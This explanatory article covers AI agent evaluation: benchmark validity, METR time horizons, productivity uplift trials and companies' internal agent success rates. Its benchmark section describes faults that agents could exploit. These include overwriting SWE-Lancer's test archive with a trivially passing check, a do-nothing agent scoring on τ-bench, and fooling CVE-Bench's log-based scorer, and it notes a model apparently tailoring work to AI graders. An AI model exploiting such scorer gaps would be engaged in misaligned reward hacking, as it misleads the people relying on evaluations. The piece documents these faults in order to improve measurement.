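It isn't clear what a three-year time horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but as of January 2026, all of METR's tasks were self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone.

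## Why agent benchmark scores can mislead in either direction

A time horizon means little if METR's tasks test the wrong skill or its programs score them wrongly, and every other agent benchmark has the same weakness. A test has construct validity, a concept AI researchers took from psychological testing, if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes several ways to check this. For example, a benchmark for hotel agents that contained only simple date changes would lack content validity, because it would cover a small part of the job. If agents with high scores then mishandled real bookings, the benchmark would also lack predictive validity.

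Benchmarks can have large gaps in coverage. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. A model's tendency to invent facts accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and none of it concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

### Faulty tasks and faulty scorers

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate faults in the tasks from faults in the scoring. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the ability being tested, or can't complete it despite having that ability. It lacks outcome validity if the scorer passes incorrect work or fails correct work.

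Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting results. The errors reached 100% in relative terms, and in the worst case an entire score could be spurious. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the contents of the password-protected test archive without the password. An agent could replace the tests with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The finding doesn't show that any ranked agent had done this.

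τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, had a less obvious fault. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The scorer checked only that nothing had changed. An agent that did nothing at all therefore scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Other agents' scores weren't necessarily 38 points too high, since a good agent would earn those points by understanding the rules. But a middling score is hard to interpret. An agent that scored 50% might have completed only 19% of the tasks that required it to do something.

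Zhu and colleagues fixed the faults they found in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One kind of attack tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, then times the reply. CVE-Bench's scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log, where it could appear without having run, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. A second fault was found because agents passed another type of attack suspiciously often. They could reach a supposedly forbidden server directly, without first breaking into the website. The repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

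### What inflates a score

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what agents can do in real use because of how people design the tests. Designers prefer tasks with precise instructions and automatic scoring. Developers can easily train models on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than usefulness in messier work. Designers also tend to keep runs short and cheap, so scores can understate what an agent would achieve with more time and money.

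Training can inflate a score without any cheating. Sometimes the benchmark's own tasks end up in the training data, but a model may also practise on thousands of similar tasks with the same kind of scorer. That practice makes it better at the benchmark, and perhaps at some real work, but the gain may not carry over to tasks that look different. The cause of an inflated score is hard to identify from outside, as it was when Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when METR's public tasks were excluded.

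Gaps in a benchmark's tests can also inflate scores. KernelBench asks agents to write code for graphics processors and tests it on random numbers that always come in the same shapes and memory layouts. An agent can therefore pass with code that would fail on other layouts, even if it wasn't looking for a gap in the tests. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points.

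Some models do seem to tailor their work to the scorer, though. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the model seemed very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one writer's impression, not a controlled test, but it matters because many benchmarks use a model as the judge. The judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply as correct whenever a task had no valid answer.

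Code can also pass every test and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a manually checked part of SWE-bench, counts a bug as fixed if the new code passes a set of tests. According to earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass without a correct fix on 5.2% of its tasks. The leading agents had such similar scores that these false passes were enough to make 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard incorrect.

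A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, might reject even a correct fix because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. Tests rarely check for these problems, which may help explain why agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

### What deflates a score

A benchmark with wrong official answers will mark correct work as wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. For 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on those 99 questions, and a model could score 95% only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't test agents, but wrong official answers would have the same effect on any benchmark.

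Agent benchmarks can also break when the websites they rely on change. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, uses live websites for some tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. That looks more like an upper limit, since 13 is 28% of 46 and the agent would have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed every broken task.

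Other obstacles have nothing to do with the skill under test. WebArena's sites limited how many requests an agent could make, which stopped some agents from finishing. This lowered scores, while other faults in the benchmark raised them. A CAPTCHA can also stop a shopping agent that has already found the right product. In real use, the agent's owner might clear the CAPTCHA in a few seconds, and a score of zero would then badly understate how useful the agent is. But zero is about right if the owner expects the agent to work overnight without help.

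Many benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which can also make scores too high or too low. Caban describes a study that compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones. They also served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well than speakers of Standard American English, a difference that an average score would not show.

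Caban proposes estimating how much useful signal a benchmark retains by multiplying the validity of its tasks, simulation and scoring. If these retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the signal, at most 42% survives. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb and could not estimate the scoring factor for any of the five benchmark configurations studied. The 42% can't be used to correct a score, because one fault may raise the score while another lowers it.

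### One model, two scores

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, using a scaffold adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

The adapted scaffold uses the same two memory settings that had already helped GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize published more detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which show how the scaffold interacts with reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

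| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Adapted scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the standard scaffold but made little difference in the adapted one. A tester who used only the standard scaffold at medium effort would have reported 38.6% for a model that could score 99.9%. Maximum effort also cost the least in both scaffolds, perhaps because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner.

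Spending limits can still hide results. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* carried a note that it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude every run in the table. It also counted unfinished tasks as wrong. That is reasonable for a measure of efficiency, but it lowers the score of a model that could have solved more tasks with more time or money.

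The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended the standard scaffold as the fair comparison. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT and Codex already use the two memory settings, so scores obtained with them better reflect what its customers get. Both arguments are sound, and neither score is the true one. But identical conditions don't affect every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards it may handicap them more than it does models trained differently.

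Comparing scores from different scaffolds is a clearer mistake, and an easy one to make. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The July score came from the standard scaffold and the September score from the adapted one, so the almost thirteenfold rise in eight weeks partly reflects the change of scaffold. In the standard scaffold, the score still rose enormously, from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the 99.95% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

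A scaffold can also make up for a smaller computing budget. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the team Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which strictly limits computing power, with a score of 72.56%. The team used a purpose-built system that can run offline. Its score is close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard scaffold, but the competition may have used different games, so the result doesn't prove that the Tufa Labs system is better.

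Even a perfect score on these games doesn't show how well an agent will do at work. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most real situations. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its users wanted, and he reported that most feedback on the model was negative. An agent's success at finding the hidden goal of a puzzle game may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it understands what a person means.

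### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report an average, which can hide poor reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of reliability. They collected widely shared posts in which AI models made silly mistakes, and used them to decide which skills to test. They wrote new questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The test has 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants.

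The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When scoring required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8%, and one weaker model scored only 18.6%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, though it still matters to anyone who needs every answer to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

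The test also makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

These results also can't be converted into a failure rate for agents. Each question requires a single answer, so that tools and scaffolds don't affect the result, while an agent makes a long series of decisions and can sometimes notice a mistake and recover. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which is a bad sign for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen.

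In Princeton work on agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents directly on four parts of reliability. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that briefly fails. Predictability is whether its confidence is a good guide to its success, and safety concerns how much harm its failures do. An agent can do well on one part and badly on another, and the difference can matter to a user. An agent that gets a tenth of bookings wrong is much easier to supervise if it marks those bookings as doubtful, and much less dangerous if its worst mistake is to send a duplicate email.

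A leaderboard that ranks agents by accuracy would show the large gains they made between early 2024 and mid-2026. But Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved far less, which a company would also need to know before deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work.

### What benchmarks do better than other evidence

Researchers found many of these faults because benchmarks can be repeated. Zhu and colleagues could run an agent that did nothing on τ-bench and see what it scored, but nobody can rerun the first week of Moltbook with the humans removed. Researchers can also change one thing at a time when they repeat a benchmark, which is how ARC Prize could attribute a 37-percentage-point gap to GPT-6 Astra's scaffold. In a long trial such as CRUX, with one or two runs per agent, a gap like that could easily be luck.

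Benchmarks also record the number of attempts, so they can show how often a model fails. A viral post about a model miscounting coffee mugs shows only that the mistake happened once, and people share such mistakes because they are funny. Kelly and colleagues measured how often 18 models made the same kind of mistake on a fixed set of questions.

Finally, a fixed test can show a trend even if its scores are wrong in absolute terms. A faulty task that fails every agent lowers all their scores but leaves their order unchanged. The trend becomes misleading if newer models learn to exploit a fault that older ones missed, because their scores then rise without any gain in the ability being tested. The test also stops showing improvement once models reach the top of the scale. ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted scaffold can't show whether the successor to GPT-6.2 Astra is any better, while scores with the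 standard scaffold can still rise by almost 30 points.

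## Uplift studies: what people achieve with and without AI

Uplift studies try to measure how much more work people get done with an AI agent than without one. A programmer deciding whether to pay for an agent wants to know this. Benchmarks test agents on tasks that somebody else chose, but most people use agents to help with their own work.

### Why a control group matters

If a company gives its programmers an agent and they finish 30% more features than the year before, the agent may have caused the increase, but the company may also have hired better people or chosen easier features. Comparing staff who use the agent with staff who don't isn't much better, because the keenest programmers may be more productive and quicker to try new tools.

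In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people, or individual tasks, to one of two conditions. In the control condition, people use ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and in the other they also have AI. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be alike in everything except AI, so a large difference in their results is probably due to AI. Researchers also need an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, such as the time a task took or a laboratory measurement by staff who don't know which group a sample came from.

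Demonstrations have no control group. In the evidence about Devin, the closest thing to a comparison came when an Answer.AI team member gave up on Devin's attempts to build a feature and wrote it alone. Benchmarks sometimes compare agents with people, but they rarely test people working with agents. A high score can't show whether a user would have found the same answer with a search engine, or would notice when the agent's answer was wrong.

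### Developers who thought they were faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

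Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Yet the developers, who were experts on their own projects and had just done the work, believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The study found the slowdown among 16 people who knew their code extremely well, and someone new to a project might have gained more from AI help. The result is also out of date, because agents have improved a lot since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR's time horizons show.

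### Why newer trials are biased

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
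| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, so the raw data don't establish that AI helped. METR still thinks AI probably helped, and by more than these figures suggest, because of the people and tasks missing from the trial.

More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

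For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer submits all five tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only one that it does, the trial would show a reduction from 60 hours to 55, a saving of about 8%. Random assignment can't fix this bias, because it arises when the developer chooses which tasks to submit, before any are assigned.

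Some of the reluctance may have come from METR cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50, rather than from how good AI was. Another problem was that one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR's argument for a larger benefit depends partly on developers' own expectations, which its first trial had shown to be unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimates that AI sped up work by 6% across the whole sample, but by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save substantial time. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, and leaving out such tasks would hide some of the benefit. But 12% is still a modest gain, and no reanalysis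 can measure AI's effect on tasks that developers never submitted.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but calls this kind of trial unreliable. The speedup is plausible, but the conclusion relies on interviews and reasoning about the bias as well as on the measurements.

METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for a shorter and more intense experiment, so that fewer developers refuse to take part. It could give every developer the same fixed tasks, though these would be less like their real work. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from withholding particular tasks but would lead even more of them to refuse. All of these designs will become more expensive as agents improve, because researchers have to pay people to do by hand work that AI could finish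 much sooner.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are a much cheaper way to estimate uplift. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and students, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

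When AI changes what people choose to do, it can increase their speed much more than the value of their work. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard far faster than they could write it by hand, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed one. A company that wants to know how much more its staff contribute should therefore ask about value, though people find it harder to estimate than speed.

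Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, a period when METR's first trial found a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the two groups did different work. But METR also examined the seven respondents with the most extreme answers, who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

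METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Selection bias is also a problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic?

The effect of AI on a whole company is harder to test, because there is no identical company working without AI to compare it with. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff instead compared Anthropic with its own past. They estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

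Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR arrived at that estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR mainly measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

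Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could mean that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its usual pace. Adding unreleased internal models made a lasting acceleration more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

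The overall judgement was not unanimous, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement also relies on evidence that the public can't check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help competitors speed up. That may well be true, but outsiders now have to trust METR's reading of material that METR itself thought had several plausible interpretations.

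METR received no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their contribution. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A before-and-after comparison can show that progress sped up, but can't easily show why. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration now. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and the staff as a whole had no consensus. Random assignment in a trial would separate the effect of AI from that of hiring,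 whereas METR's 80% is a subjective judgement.

Forecasters have still relied on it heavily. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the doubling with the 80% and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). This was the biggest reason they now expect AI systems to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

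In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR's first developer trial gives reason to doubt such self-reports. However, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that progress could double only if researchers became much faster, so a large speed-up is consistent with a doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

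The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much labour.
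3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as before.

Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak evidence for either number. Cotra assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the most uncertain part of METR's findings. The result also depends heavily on the second step. If progress rose with labour to the power of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the same two- to threefold acceleration would require only 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour. The polls collected votes by emoji, which METR considered very loose evidence.

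Other attempts to estimate the uplift at Anthropic have similar weaknesses. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided that each line is as good and as concise as before. But agents may well write longer code to do the same job, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. When Anthropic reported that Mythos had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for basic details of the underlying survey, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering.

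### Novices in a biology laboratory

One of the most important questions about uplift for governments is whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Language models now outperform experts on some written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a novice may not recognise a bad answer.

Most earlier public studies tested people on written plans or on finding information. The few laboratory studies either were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of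 them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters removed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The groups differed by one success, and two more in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the difference.

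There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The most probable effect is modest, but no effect and a doubling are both well within that range.

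Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether AI helped. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI, whereas these novices grew more sceptical of it even though it may have been helping them a little.

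### What the biology trial can't rule out

The trial found "no significant difference" with AI, but it was too small to rule out a benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they or outside forecasters expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

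The models are also out of date. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the study ended, and much stronger models have followed. Participants had the most trouble where models gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and specialised biology tools released since then make fewer of these errors.

In METR's developer trials, the estimate for returning developers went from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year. An old finding of no uplift is therefore weak evidence about a newer model, which matters especially when an attacker can wait for the next one.

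Average results for novices are also a poor guide to the worst case because a more skilled user might have got much more out of the same models. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells, so practice alone might not have helped.

The trial may also make the whole process look easier than it is. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks whose results they never had to combine, so even a large benefit would not have shown that AI enables a novice to make a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

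### Helping a person and working alone

People are still learning to use agents, which affects trials of experts as well as novices. Respondents to METR's survey had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. If they get better at choosing which tasks to hand over, their uplift will grow even without better models.

Uplift also differs from what an agent can do by itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their next steps without human help. A study of human hackers with and without AI would not have measured that ability, and might have underestimated it if the hackers had interrupted the agents or ignored good suggestions.

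AI can help people a great deal without being able to replace them. METR found that AI working without human involvement could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training models at Anthropic. But METR also judged that AI was probably the main reason the company was progressing faster, because researchers could now try many ideas they would once have skipped as too slow to implement.

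## Where the kinds of evidence disagree about the same ability

On 20 November 2026 METR reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that agents working for its own researchers finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both figures can be right, because METR and OpenAI gave agents different work and counted different things as success.

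### How companies measure their agents' work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September with a sequel in November, draws on records of how the company's researchers use coding agents. For the first version, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task succeeded, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the sequel, which reports how often agents succeeded without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) listed these results:

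| Estimated human time | Success without help, March | Success without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Somebody actually wanted these tasks done, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. But the times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed what they assigned. They may have learned which tasks agents are good at, or started assigning harder ones, which would hide some of the progress.

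Success rates for different kinds of task varied widely around the averages. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Benchmarks test programming more than almost anything else, so few people would have guessed from them that agents would do so badly on a coding task.

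In September OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because that rate is an average for agents working without help. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents and researchers together succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks, though the change of method makes the two figures hard to combine.

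Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The share depends on both how much work people give Claude and how often Claude succeeds, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

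Google's data are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which summarizes how the company designed and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card as updated on 13 October.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam argues that the data from OpenAI and Google show that METR's chart, and forecasts based on it, are badly misleading. He calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents achieve in real work and 41 times as long as those Google's agents achieve.

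Naam estimated the longer horizon in both ratios, which METR did not measure, by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the METR horizon expected for that score. For the leading models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The 33-fold gap is therefore between 12 minutes and roughly 6.6 hours.

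The 26.7-hour figure looks too high for an 80% horizon, because it almost equals the 50% horizon METR measured in November for the best public models, and an agent's 80% horizon should be several times shorter than its 50% horizon. The 6.6-hour figure behind the 33-fold ratio is more plausible.

OpenAI's published success rates roughly support the 12-minute figure. If tasks in the two bands typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's type of curve to the October rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This estimate is crude because it extends a curve based on two points to much shorter tasks. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, and METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is 12 times as long. A good part of the 33-fold gap therefore comes from comparing at 80%.

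The choice of success rate matters even more for Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. He compared 80% horizons from June to October. A curve fitted to OpenAI's March figures gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. By this estimate, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is still rapid growth, though slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

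The 80% horizon could stay low because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. A researcher might ask for something impossible or forget to give the agent access to a file. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the tasks were impossible for anyone to complete. No agent could then exceed 80%, however short the tasks were. Leaving those tasks out would raise OpenAI's October rates to 57.5% and 43.8%, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. The 6.6-hour figure would then be nine times the 80% horizon.

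OpenAI and METR also define success differently. METR gives agents complete instructions, so they shouldn't need to ask anything. A researcher at OpenAI may type a short request and plan to correct the agent along the way. The task then doesn't count as an unassisted success, even if everything went as intended. The two may also measure task length differently. METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, METR might give a much longer time for a task that OpenAI puts at two hours.

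A 33-fold gap, or about one and a half orders of magnitude, is also within the range METR expects. It has said that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. The outlet added that people disagree about what this means.

None of this helps someone who wants an agent to finish a job overnight. Vague requests and missing files are part of that job, and Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon is a bad guide to how it will go. His evidence that METR's trend is wrong is much weaker, because most of it depends on a converted score and on the success rate at which the gap looks largest.

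### Agents judged like employees

Epoch AI, which produces the capabilities index, tested agents on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agents had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the standards it expects of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

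That figure is the share of Epoch's criteria that the agents' work met, so an agent could score 65% without finishing a single job to Epoch's satisfaction. Earlier, in February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. He predicted then that this would change by the end of the decade. AI has probably improved since, but a score that gives partial credit will generally look better than a count of finished tasks.

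Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be so far ahead that data from OpenAI and Google are unrepresentative. The tie at the top is evidence against this, and Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models were roughly level on its index too. Anthropic therefore has no large lead among public models, though it could have one in the models it uses internally.

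METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful. But according to Newsroom America, they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, while they rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

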